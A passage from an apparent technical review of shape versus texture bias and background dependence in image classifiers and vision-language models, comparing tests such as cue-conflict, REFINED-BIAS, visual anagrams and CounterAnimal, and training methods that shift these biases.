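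Comparisons within a column are safer because the manipulation is the same for every model. The basic ResNet-50 is more fragile than people when the pieces are small. It kept 83% of its accuracy when the object was split into nine shuffled pieces, so it could classify these photographs largely without the overall arrangement.

A practical advantage of suppression is that it works on any set of images, including those where combining one class's shape with another's texture would make no sense. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on medical and aerial images. In the medical sets, the most characteristic drop in performance came from removing colour, except for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing away texture hurt performance most in the aerial sets, where classes such as farmland are distinguished largely by surface pattern. Given these differences, ImageNet results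 are a poor guide to which features models rely on in either field.

### Showing each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues built a test called REFINED-BIAS that presents shape and texture in separate images. They define texture as a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of different sizes. They define shape as geometric structure that does not repeat, including the overall outline and distinctive local parts. For example, an iPod and a comic book have similar rectangular outlines but different parts inside.

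The test has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as hourglass and clock, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, have a distinctive surface. For the shape images, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. The researchers then removed unclear results by hand.

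People recognised 99% of these shapes and 87% of the textures. Agreement between them was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, so the textures are far clearer than the original ones.

The scoring uses the position of the correct label in a network's ranking of all its labels:

sensitivity = average of 1 / rank of the correct label

Each network gets one score for shape and another for texture, with first place earning 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. Its preference for shape is the shape score divided by the sum of the two, and readers can check that preference against the scores themselves.

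| Network | Original shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, a modern recipe | 19% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| BagNet-9, limited to 9-pixel patches | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |

On the original test, adversarial training appears to make ResNet-50 recognise objects by shape. On the alternative test, the adversarially trained network is worse than the standard one on both shape and texture. The modern training recipe improved both, but the original score does not show this. BagNet-9 is a good check on the method because it sees only tiny patches, so it should do well on texture and fail on contours.

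Kim and colleagues' main finding is that, among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those more sensitive to both shape and texture also tend to be more accurate on ImageNet. The standard ResNet-50 shows almost no preference for either cue. Reducing the numerical precision of networks produced another false improvement, in which shape bias on the original test rose while sensitivity to each cue and ordinary accuracy fell.

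The new test also has weaknesses. Its shapes and textures come from different classes, so a network's preference partly reflects which classes it recognises better, such as hourglasses over strawberries. The test never sets the two cues against each other, so it cannot show which one a network follows when a picture has both. The results also depend on the choice of classes. All four kinds of training expected to favour shape had a statistically significant effect with the chosen classes, but none did with less distinctive ones. The researchers also judged their test partly by whether it confirmed those expectations, which is a somewhat circular way to show that it is better than Burgert's or Tartaglini's.

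### The same parts in a different arrangement

Unlike REFINED-BIAS and the 6-by-6 shuffle, the visual anagrams used by Doshi and colleagues isolate overall form. Each anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. An image generator produced each pair by adjusting the pieces until both arrangements looked right. Because the pieces are identical, a network that just adds up evidence from each piece cannot tell the two pictures apart.

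A network scores on a pair only if it names both animals correctly. There are nine animals, so guessing would succeed on one pair in 81 (about 1.2%). On 72 pairs, ResNet-50 scored 17%. A standard vision transformer scored 24%, and a transformer of the same size from SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, scored 78%, although the two transformers had similar ImageNet accuracy (76% and 75%). The best models scored nearly as high as people.

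Networks limited to small patches scored only 1% to 6%, even though they could have used a shortcut based only on the places where two pieces meet, which differ between the pictures. In another experiment, Doshi and colleagues restricted which parts of the image a transformer could compare. DINOv2, a high-scoring model trained without labels, did much worse when each patch in its middle layers could exchange information only with close neighbours, but about as well as before when patches could exchange information only with distant ones.

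The pictures look like paintings, and this unfamiliar style could explain some of ResNet-50's failures, but probably not all of them. In every layer of ResNet-50, including the last, the representations of two pictures with the same pieces were more alike than those of two different pictures of the same animal. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, another high scorer, the two pictures of the same animal were more alike.

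Shape bias and anagram scores were only moderately correlated across the 86 models (0.64). Networks trained on style-transferred images had much higher shape bias but hardly better anagram scores, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' results on IllusionBench.

### The case that networks still choose texture

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, defends the original conclusion. Kayyam accepts that background texture confounds the older test, but he objects to Burgert and colleagues' method because it removes only part of each cue. His own experiment uses 28-by-28-pixel images with the simplest possible cues. Every square contains a striped pattern and every circle a dotted one, at random sizes and positions. A model can classify every training image correctly using either cue alone.

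Kayyam trained four kinds of small network from scratch, ten times each, on 5,000 images. All of them performed almost perfectly when each shape had its usual texture. When he put dots in the squares and stripes in the circles, accuracy collapsed because the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict test and the suppression test gave consistent results. A convolutional network that keeps only its strongest internal signals relied more on shape, but this advantage disappeared on textured digits and clothing.

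The experiment shows that networks can ignore shape even when it is a perfectly reliable cue, but it is weaker evidence that they prefer texture itself. Stripes fill the whole object, while at this size a square and a circle differ mainly at the corners. Wolff and Wolff's results would predict the same outcome from the number of pixels alone. In the texture-only test, the pattern filled the entire image, which gave texture a further advantage. Kayyam attributes the bias to the design of convolutional networks, but his comparison included networks without convolutions. Whether design or training data causes the bias is a separate question.

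The abstract of the conference paper *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* makes the stronger claim that what looks like shape use is typically a response to local fragments that does not capture how they relate. Burgert and colleagues' own figures fit this claim well, since shuffling nine large pieces of each image reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance only slightly.

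### Different meanings of "shape"

Much of the disagreement comes from how each group defines shape. For example, groups may disagree about whether a network uses shape if it recognises a cat from the contour of one ear, wherever the ear is.

| Source | What counts as shape | Does the ear count? |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | The contours that describe an object's 3D form | Unclear; many ears together would be texture |
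| Burgert and colleagues | Outline and the contours of parts | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Geometry that does not repeat, overall or local | Yes |
| Doshi and colleagues | The arrangement of the parts | No |
| Kayyam | Global form and the relations between parts | No |

"CNNs are not biased towards texture" and "CNNs don't see shape" can therefore both describe the same network. The evidence so far suggests that a standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on local pieces of the image and makes little use of their arrangement. Baker and colleagues had earlier found similar evidence using scrambled silhouettes. Researchers still dispute how much of the information in those pieces is contour and how much is surface pattern, and no test yet separates the two cleanly while keeping them at equal strength.

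### What a tester should report

A useful report of a cue-conflict test gives the shares of all images on which the model's answer matched the shape, the texture or neither. It gives these shares both with and without texture in the background, and lists the labels the model could choose from.

In a suppression test, researchers should apply each manipulation at several strengths and report how much of both cues remains at each strength, because one setting per cue cannot show which cue matters more. They should also report results for each class and include a control with similar seams or blur but an intact object.

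Researchers who claim that a model uses shape should report how large the image pieces were that it needed. If a model stays accurate when they rearrange 75-pixel pieces, they can conclude that it recognises parts of that size. To conclude that it recognises the whole object, they need a test like the anagrams, where the parts stay the same and only their arrangement changes.

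## Training changes that shift models from texture to shape

Small details are nearly enough to classify ImageNet photographs, so training on them does little to make a network learn whole shapes. Brendel and Bethge (2019) demonstrated this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, using a modified ResNet-50 called a BagNet. They replaced many of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, so that each final feature depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A BagNet scores every patch for every class and averages the scores over the image. Rearranging the patches would leave the average unchanged, so the network cannot use how an object's parts fit together.

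The patch scores also show which parts of an image led to an answer. BagNets often recognised tench from the angler's fingers against a greenish background. They recognised book jackets from the text on the cover and confused them with printed T-shirts and websites.

Ordinary networks also rely on local patterns, to varying degrees. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled the layout of photographs but kept the local patterns, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also found that masking several patches at once in VGG-16 had roughly the same effect as adding up the effects of masking each one alone, provided the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. This is what would happen if the network scored each area separately. Deeper networks combined information from distant areas more.

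### Training on stylised photographs

Geirhos and colleagues created a training set, Stylized-ImageNet, in which local detail no longer indicates the label. For each ImageNet photograph, a program picks one of 79,434 paintings at random and repaints the photograph in its style. The program changes the average and spread of each filter's responses to match those of the painting, then converts the result back into an image. A lemur keeps its label and most of its outline, but its fur becomes brushwork unrelated to lemurs. The researchers used a different style-transfer method for their cue-conflict test, so a network could not do well on it just by adapting to one program's quirks.

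BagNets and an ordinary ResNet-50 were trained and tested on each set. The figures show how often the correct label was among the model's top five guesses.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50, no restriction | 92.9% | 79.0% |

The stylised images reduced accuracy more when the patches were smaller. Repainting probably distorts small contours as well as surface texture, so the table shows that both kinds of local detail became less useful.

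Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. It also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues tried training on both kinds of image together. They then used each network as the first stage of an object detector, which draws a box around each object and names it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy, first guess | Detection score |
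|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 70.6 |
| Both together | 74.59% | 74.0 |
| Both together, then ImageNet again | 76.72% | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the better detection to the network's use of shape, since a box has to fit an object's outline. The table doesn't support this very well, because the network with 81% shape bias detected objects no better than the standard one. The score rose only when the training included both kinds of image, and the greater variety of images could explain that just as easily.

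The network trained only on stylised images was better at handling almost every distortion the researchers tested, including added noise and reduced contrast, although none of these distortions appeared in its training images. Blur was the exception. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 artificial corruptions such as noise, fog and JPEG compression, training on both stylised and ordinary images lowered the overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3. Another drawback of stylised training is that it can make a network rely more on watermarks.

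### Cropping less and varying the photographs more

Changing how training photographs are cropped can make a network more shape-biased without the use of paintings. Developers usually train a network on a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, suspected that this contributes to texture bias, because such a crop may contain plenty of fur but not the animal's outline. When they always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%. ImageNet accuracy fell by almost six points in both.

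They also altered half of the training photographs at random. Rotating them by quarter turns had no effect on shape bias, while adding noise raised it to 30.7%, the largest effect of any single alteration. The effects added up when they combined several changes. In the next table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's classes.

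| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colours distorted | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

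Shape bias rose both because answers that matched the shape increased, from 11.7% to 38.3% of the cue-conflict images, and because answers that matched the texture fell, from 48.4% to 23.3%.

High shape bias usually came with some loss of accuracy on photographs, but a moderate increase in shape bias can occur without one. A ResNet-50 trained for much longer with random crops, colour distortion and blur reached 40.4% shape bias and 76.3% accuracy, compared with 21.9% and 75.8% for the standard version.

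### Imitating the development of human vision

Lu and colleagues used blur and colour too, but changed them gradually during training. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25 and turned them into a schedule for three properties of the training images:

- Sharpness: the program blurs the image, heavily at first and then less and less.
- Contrast: the program treats the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and deletes those weaker than a threshold. The threshold falls as the simulated child grows.
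- Colour: the program mixes the image with a greyscale copy and gradually increases the share of colour.

The models are ResNet-50s trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Training simulates a child's developing vision, with three visual abilities improving together, each at roughly the rate measured in people. The three versions of the model differ partly in whether the simulated child ages one, two or four months with each pass through the training set. The tests use ordinary sharp images.

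| Version | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34% | 63.0% |
| Four months per pass | 70% | 65.0% |
| Two months per pass | 83% | about 4 points below standard |
| One month per pass | 90% | not given |

The second row is the most useful result here because shape bias doubled and accuracy rose slightly. The method also raised shape bias on ImageNet and in eight other networks, including vision transformers.

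Contrast had the largest effect. A network trained with only the contrast schedule reached a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three together. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that strong wave patterns carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly carry texture. Blur removes fine patterns however strong they are, so it also removes sharp outlines.

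The order also mattered. As a control, the researchers trained a network on the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. Its shape bias was clearly lower than that of the network trained in chronological order.

Lu and colleagues then tested the two-month version on 16 kinds of damaged image. At high severity, its accuracy was about twice that of the standard network for noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as high for faults such as compression and missing pixels. It also resisted adversarial attacks better, with 39% accuracy under the strongest setting of one common attack, compared with 11% for the standard network. The blur results are less impressive because the network had trained on blurred images.

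### Steering a finished model with a prompt

Users can try to change a generative vision-language model's preference for shape or texture without retraining it, by asking for one or the other in the prompt. Gavrikov and colleagues found that asking for texture usually had more effect. Asking for shape often gave much the same answers as a neutral question, probably because the models already leaned toward shape. Replacing "shape" and "texture" with synonyms also changed the answers, so the models were responding to the meaning of the request and not just to one familiar word. Even the best prompts the researchers found shifted the preference only partway.

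Vision-language models seem to choose between shape and texture largely in the language model. The image-processing part passes on information about both, but the three models examined then assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers for only 17.7% of images.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of prompting depends heavily on the cue. One of their seven tests is related to shape versus texture, though they did not test that contrast itself. It combines the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another. Among answers that matched either object, four recent models gave the coarse object 57% to 68% of the time when prompted for it, and the fine-detail object 48% to 67% of the time when prompted for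 that. By contrast, when two objects stood side by side, prompts could direct every model to the left or right one almost 100% of the time. Showing a model five solved examples hardly ever worked for any cue, even when the model could state the rule behind the examples.

The same researchers trained probes on every layer of the models to see what information each held. The best probes identified left and right objects with 96% to 99% accuracy, but coarse and fine ones with at most 72%. A prompt can hardly select information that never reaches the language model in a usable form, so they trained 32 steering tokens, small sets of numbers that enter the image-processing part with the image while the rest of the model stays unchanged. In two models, these tokens raised coarse answers to about 99% and fine answers to 87% and 99%, on classes not used to train the tokens.

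This supports the idea of a bottleneck in the image-processing part but doesn't prove it. The steering tokens also pass into the language model, where they act as a kind of learned prompt, and this may account for some of the improvement.

### Whether the data or the design causes the bias

Researchers have raised the shape bias of the same ResNet-50 design from about 20% to 62% with altered photographs, 81% with stylised ones and 90% with the developmental schedule. *Position*, the conference paper that attributes apparent shape use to local fragments, also argues that texture bias is rooted in network design and that data and training methods alone cannot explain it. These results are evidence against that argument, since changing the data should achieve little if it is right.

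Changing a model's design while keeping the same training data has had much less effect. Hermann and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with a version that replaced every convolution with attention, the mechanism that lets parts of an image exchange information in a vision transformer. The shape bias was 23.2% for the standard model and 20.2% for the attention version. CORnet-S, a network whose design imitates the primate visual system, scored 20.3%.

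They also tested whether shape is harder for networks to learn than texture. They trained some AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to classify images by shape and others to classify the same images by texture. In the fairest of the three image sets, each image showed a large letter made of copies of a small one, such as an H made of little Ts. The two tasks had the same 26 possible answers and differed only in scale. Both architectures learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large letter. The large letter can't be identified from the small letters alone, so the networks must have used some information about how they were arranged.

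Kayyam's experiment with striped squares and dotted circles had the opposite result, but it is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' experiment. His networks could get every training image right from texture alone and did so, while theirs had to use shape. When both cues work, a preference for texture could still come from the design, or from the larger area that his textures covered.

Networks after standard training also contain more shape information than their answers suggest. Hermann and colleagues could decode the shape of cue-conflict images from a late layer of ResNet-50 with 66% accuracy, compared with 81% for texture. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape was easier to decode than texture (78% against 66%). Some of this shape information was lost in the final steps before the output.

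The kind of training image matters, not just the number. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) measured a shape bias of 21% in a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional photographs, the same as in the standard network. ImageNet's labels are not the only cause of texture bias either. Hermann and colleagues thought that ImageNet's many dog breeds, which have similar shapes, might force networks to rely on texture. But networks that learned their features without labels still preferred texture, with shape biases of 14% to 47%.

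*Position* is more convincing if "shape" means the relations between parts. On IllusionBench's hidden shapes, a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images scored 14%, only slightly above the 9% of a standard ResNet-50. Stylised training had changed which cues the network relied on but did little to improve its recognition of how parts are arranged. A ResNet-50 trained on the developmental schedule scored 36%, however, so this weakness also depends partly on training. A network's design limits which cues it can use, with BagNets as the extreme case. But the designs in common use allow a wide range of shape bias, and within that range the training images have had a larger effect than the design.

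### Whether more shape bias makes a network robust

Geirhos and colleagues argued that shape-based networks are more robust because noise, rain and snow disturb local texture but leave an object's shape fairly intact. Their training on stylised images increased shape bias and robustness. But it also exposed the network to far more varied images, which alone could have made it more robust.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They used 20 ImageNet classes and a small ResNet. To teach shape without painting styles, they converted photographs into edge maps (black-and-white drawings of the contours). They also applied painting styles to the edge maps, and blended the stylised edge maps with the original photographs. The first network in the table was trained only on photographs.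 Each of the others was trained on one kind of image, then on a mixture of that kind and ordinary photographs. All the networks had about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table gives each network's number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, and its average accuracy over ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
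|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers and slightly reduced robustness. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers, fewer than any other except the one trained on photographs alone. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles make networks more robust, especially when the images still resemble photographs, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as painting styles.

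A hundred test images is not many, but the differences are large, and the researchers found the same pattern with 200 classes and larger networks. Edge maps may teach the wrong kind of shape use. A network that learns to follow thin lines may fail when noise breaks them up, while one that uses an object's broad form might not. If so, the usual shape-bias score cannot identify the kind of shape use that helps.

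Gavrikov and Keuper found similar results in a broader comparison of 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias was related only to accuracy on sketches, cartoons and stylised images, and the relation was moderate. Part of it may exist because some of the networks had trained on stylised images. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias near 50% resisted attacks best, and accuracy fell as shape bias moved above or below that level.

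Whether shape bias goes with higher accuracy depends on which networks are compared. Hermann and colleagues compared 16 architectures with the same training settings and found that shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy. Better architectures may extract more of every cue, whereas pushing a single architecture towards shape can make it lose useful texture information.

Later methods have again raised shape bias and accuracy on altered images together. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes networks that learned from silhouettes before the main part of their training. These networks relied more on shape and were significantly more accurate across 17 sets of altered images. Lu and colleagues' developmental schedule is the most striking example. But neither result shows that shape bias caused the improvement, because the training changed other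 things too. In Lu and colleagues' separate tests, training with blur or muted colour helped mainly against blur and JPEG compression, and hardly at all against noise or weather. Ordinary practice with similar damage would have the same effect. The benefit of the contrast schedule is harder to explain this way, because it helped against most kinds of damage.

Smoother filters may be another common cause of robustness and shape bias in adversarially trained networks. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) describes networks with a strong shape bias and simpler internal features than standard ones, and suggests that smoother filters might reduce sensitivity to fine noise. Such filters would also respond less to fine texture, so a network could become more robust and more shape-biased without either change causing the other.

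Hermann and colleagues' results show that a large increase in shape bias can bring only a small improvement in recognising sketches. Colour distortion and blur raised shape bias by 11 points and accuracy on sketches by almost 7, without reducing accuracy on photographs. The remaining changes raised shape bias from 30.7% to 62.2%, but improved accuracy on sketches by only 1.5 points and lowered it on photographs by 5.7.

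A fairer test would change shape bias while keeping the training images the same. Lu and colleagues' comparison of chronological and shuffled schedules comes close, because both networks are trained on the same range of degraded images but end up with different shape biases. If the chronological network were also more accurate on noisy and foggy images, that would be much better evidence that shape bias helps. For now, a classifier's accuracy on foggy images is a better guide to how well it will work in fog than its shape bias.

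## Measuring how much a model depends on the background

The background is everything in an image outside the labelled object, including any other objects. In an early controlled study of its influence, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement) in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained a network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images from the same locations on other days and from nine new locations. Its error rate was 19.1% at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

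A new location brings a new background, but often also a different type of camera, lighting and angle. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. The difference shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background contributed, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Cropping also enlarges the animal, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the background.

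Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, point out that a new region may also have species absent from the training images. They recommend using a general detector to find the animals, then training a classifier on a small set of local labels. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 images, along with photographs from the Serengeti, to test how well models perform when moved to another region.

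### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

To isolate the background, Xiao and colleagues kept the object the same and changed what was behind it. Their procedure has four steps.

1. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. This dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class.
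2. A program traced the outline of each object and cut it out. The researchers removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.
3. To make a background without an object, they deleted the whole rectangle around the object and filled the hole with copies of a strip from the surrounding scene. They avoided AI tools for this because such a tool might have learned, for example, to fill a hole in a flower with an insect.
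4. They pasted each object onto a background from another image. The background came from the same class, from a class chosen at random, or from the next class on the list, which is always a wrong one.

The same-class version controls for the effects of pasting, including any traces of the original scene left around the object. A ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of photographs from the nine classes classified 96.3% of the original images correctly. It scored 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones, so its background gap is 14.3 points.

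The control is imperfect because the classes are broad. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so the same-class test may put a penguin in a jungle. The gap doesn't count any accuracy lost this way and may therefore understate how much a model depends on a suitable background.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Original images | Same-class background | Random background | Gap (points) | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
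| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| Larger nine-class set | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 43.6% |
| ImageNet-9 | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 | 40.5% |
| ImageNet-9 objects on random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 | 14.6% |

Across several architectures, the gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the larger nine-class set. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why ImageNet training reduces the gap. Training networks to distinguish 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones lowered it by only 2.3 points, and in a separate experiment the amount of training data made almost no difference.

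### How often the background decides the answer

Xiao and colleagues report three other figures, all of which need careful interpretation. The first is the accuracy of networks trained only on images with the object removed. These networks classified 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The background may not account for all of this accuracy, because a network trained only on cut-out objects against black still scored about 23% on images with the object removed. Xiao and colleagues think it used the size of the filled-in rectangle, which is a clue to the object's size.

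They also found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background led the network to misclassify the object as the background's class. This figure is a worst case. The most effective insect background made a network answer "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects, and most backgrounds were far less misleading.

The third figure is that the network needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. It got these right in the original photograph but wrong when the object was on a random background. The 35% is probably too high because this comparison lacks the same-class control. For the network in the table's third row, 12 of the 32 points lost on random backgrounds were also lost on same-class ones. The researchers found the opposite effect, in which an image's own background causes the error, in only about 3% of images, so the background helps far more often than it hurts on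 an ordinary test set.

### Training on random backgrounds

When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds (last row of the table), the gap disappeared. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 53.6% to 71.5%, and accuracy on images with the object removed fell almost to chance. But accuracy on the original photographs dropped from 86.0% to 73.2%.

Most of the 13-point drop seems to come from training on cut-and-pasted images, rather than from losing the information in the background. A network trained on objects pasted onto same-class backgrounds, which still indicated the label, scored 75.0% on the original images. That was only about two points better than the network trained on random backgrounds. Better cut-outs might therefore avoid much of the drop.

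On these figures, the network trained on random backgrounds has the higher average accuracy only if more than about 41% of the images have a random background. Someone who cares most about accuracy on the worst group would choose it even if that share were much lower.

### Knowing about backgrounds and depending on them

A network's accuracy on backgrounds alone is a poor measure of how much it depends on them. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 networks on ImageNet photographs with the object covered in white. ResNet-18 chose the right label out of 1,000 for 0.9% of the images, and the most accurate network did so for 5.9%. But the more accurate networks also lost less accuracy when the researchers kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern. Better networks extract more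 information from both the background and the object, so a larger share of the decision can depend on the object even as background-only accuracy rises.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, avoided cutting and pasting altogether. They added random noise either to the object or to the background of about 5,000 test images, using outlines drawn by hand, and compared the damage:

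relative foreground sensitivity = (B − F) / (2 × the smaller of M and 1 − M)

B is accuracy with noise in the background, F is accuracy with noise on the object, and M is the average of the two. The division adjusts for the fact that B and F cannot differ much when a model is very robust or very fragile. If B is 80% and F is 60%, M is 70% and the result is 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33. A negative result means that background noise lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

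Models were usually more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background, but the reverse was often true for ships and birds. ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest scores of all the groups. Such training also raises shape bias on the original cue-conflict test, so it can make a model look better on a texture test and worse on a background test. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training didn't narrow the background gap. The noise test has its own weakness, since noise in a region may lower a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't use what the region shows.

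### Real photographs and CLIP-type models

The CounterAnimal test, introduced in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), avoids the slightly unnatural look of pasted objects by using real photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. The researchers downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and, for each animal, put the background with the highest accuracy in an "easy" group and the one with the lowest in a "hard" group. They kept only animals for which accuracy differed by more than five points between the two backgrounds, which left 45 classes with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For instance, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

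| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
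| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, a recent CNN | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Every CLIP model did worse on the hard photographs. The drop was smaller for larger models and for models trained on carefully filtered data, but adding more data alone had no consistent effect. In an easier version of the test with 20 possible labels, the accuracy of two generative models built on CLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA 1.5, dropped by 8 and 10 points, but they got fewer than half of even the easy photographs right. Both are far behind the vision-language models of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

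Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to these background changes. The comparison favours the ImageNet models, however, because the researchers used a CLIP model to choose the groups. They did this to expose CLIP's weaknesses, since they thought older tests mainly exposed those of ImageNet models. Their result refutes the idea that CLIP training removes reliance on backgrounds, but it doesn't show that ImageNet models rely on them less in general. A split chosen with a ResNet-50 might well favour CLIP.

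### Whether the hard photographs isolate the background

A more serious objection is that real photographs with different backgrounds also differ in other ways. Flamingos in the easy group are in water and those in the hard group are against the sky, so their poses differ too. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) argues that most of the errors models make on CounterAnimal have little to do with the background.

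They used an attribution map, which shows the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Their method groups similar patches together, blocks CLIP from using each group in turn, and measures how much the match between image and label weakens. They counted an error as background-driven if the influential area lay mainly in the background. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. By these figures, the background explains about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points of extra error on the hard photographs. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

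This is good evidence against treating the whole drop as background reliance, but 1.4 points may be too low. A model can rely mostly on a jaguar's spots, assign nearly equal probabilities to "jaguar" and "cheetah", and give the wrong answer because of the grass. The attribution map would highlight the animal, and the error would count as a confusion between similar classes. Testing for this would require putting the animals from the hard photographs onto the easy backgrounds and counting how many answers change.

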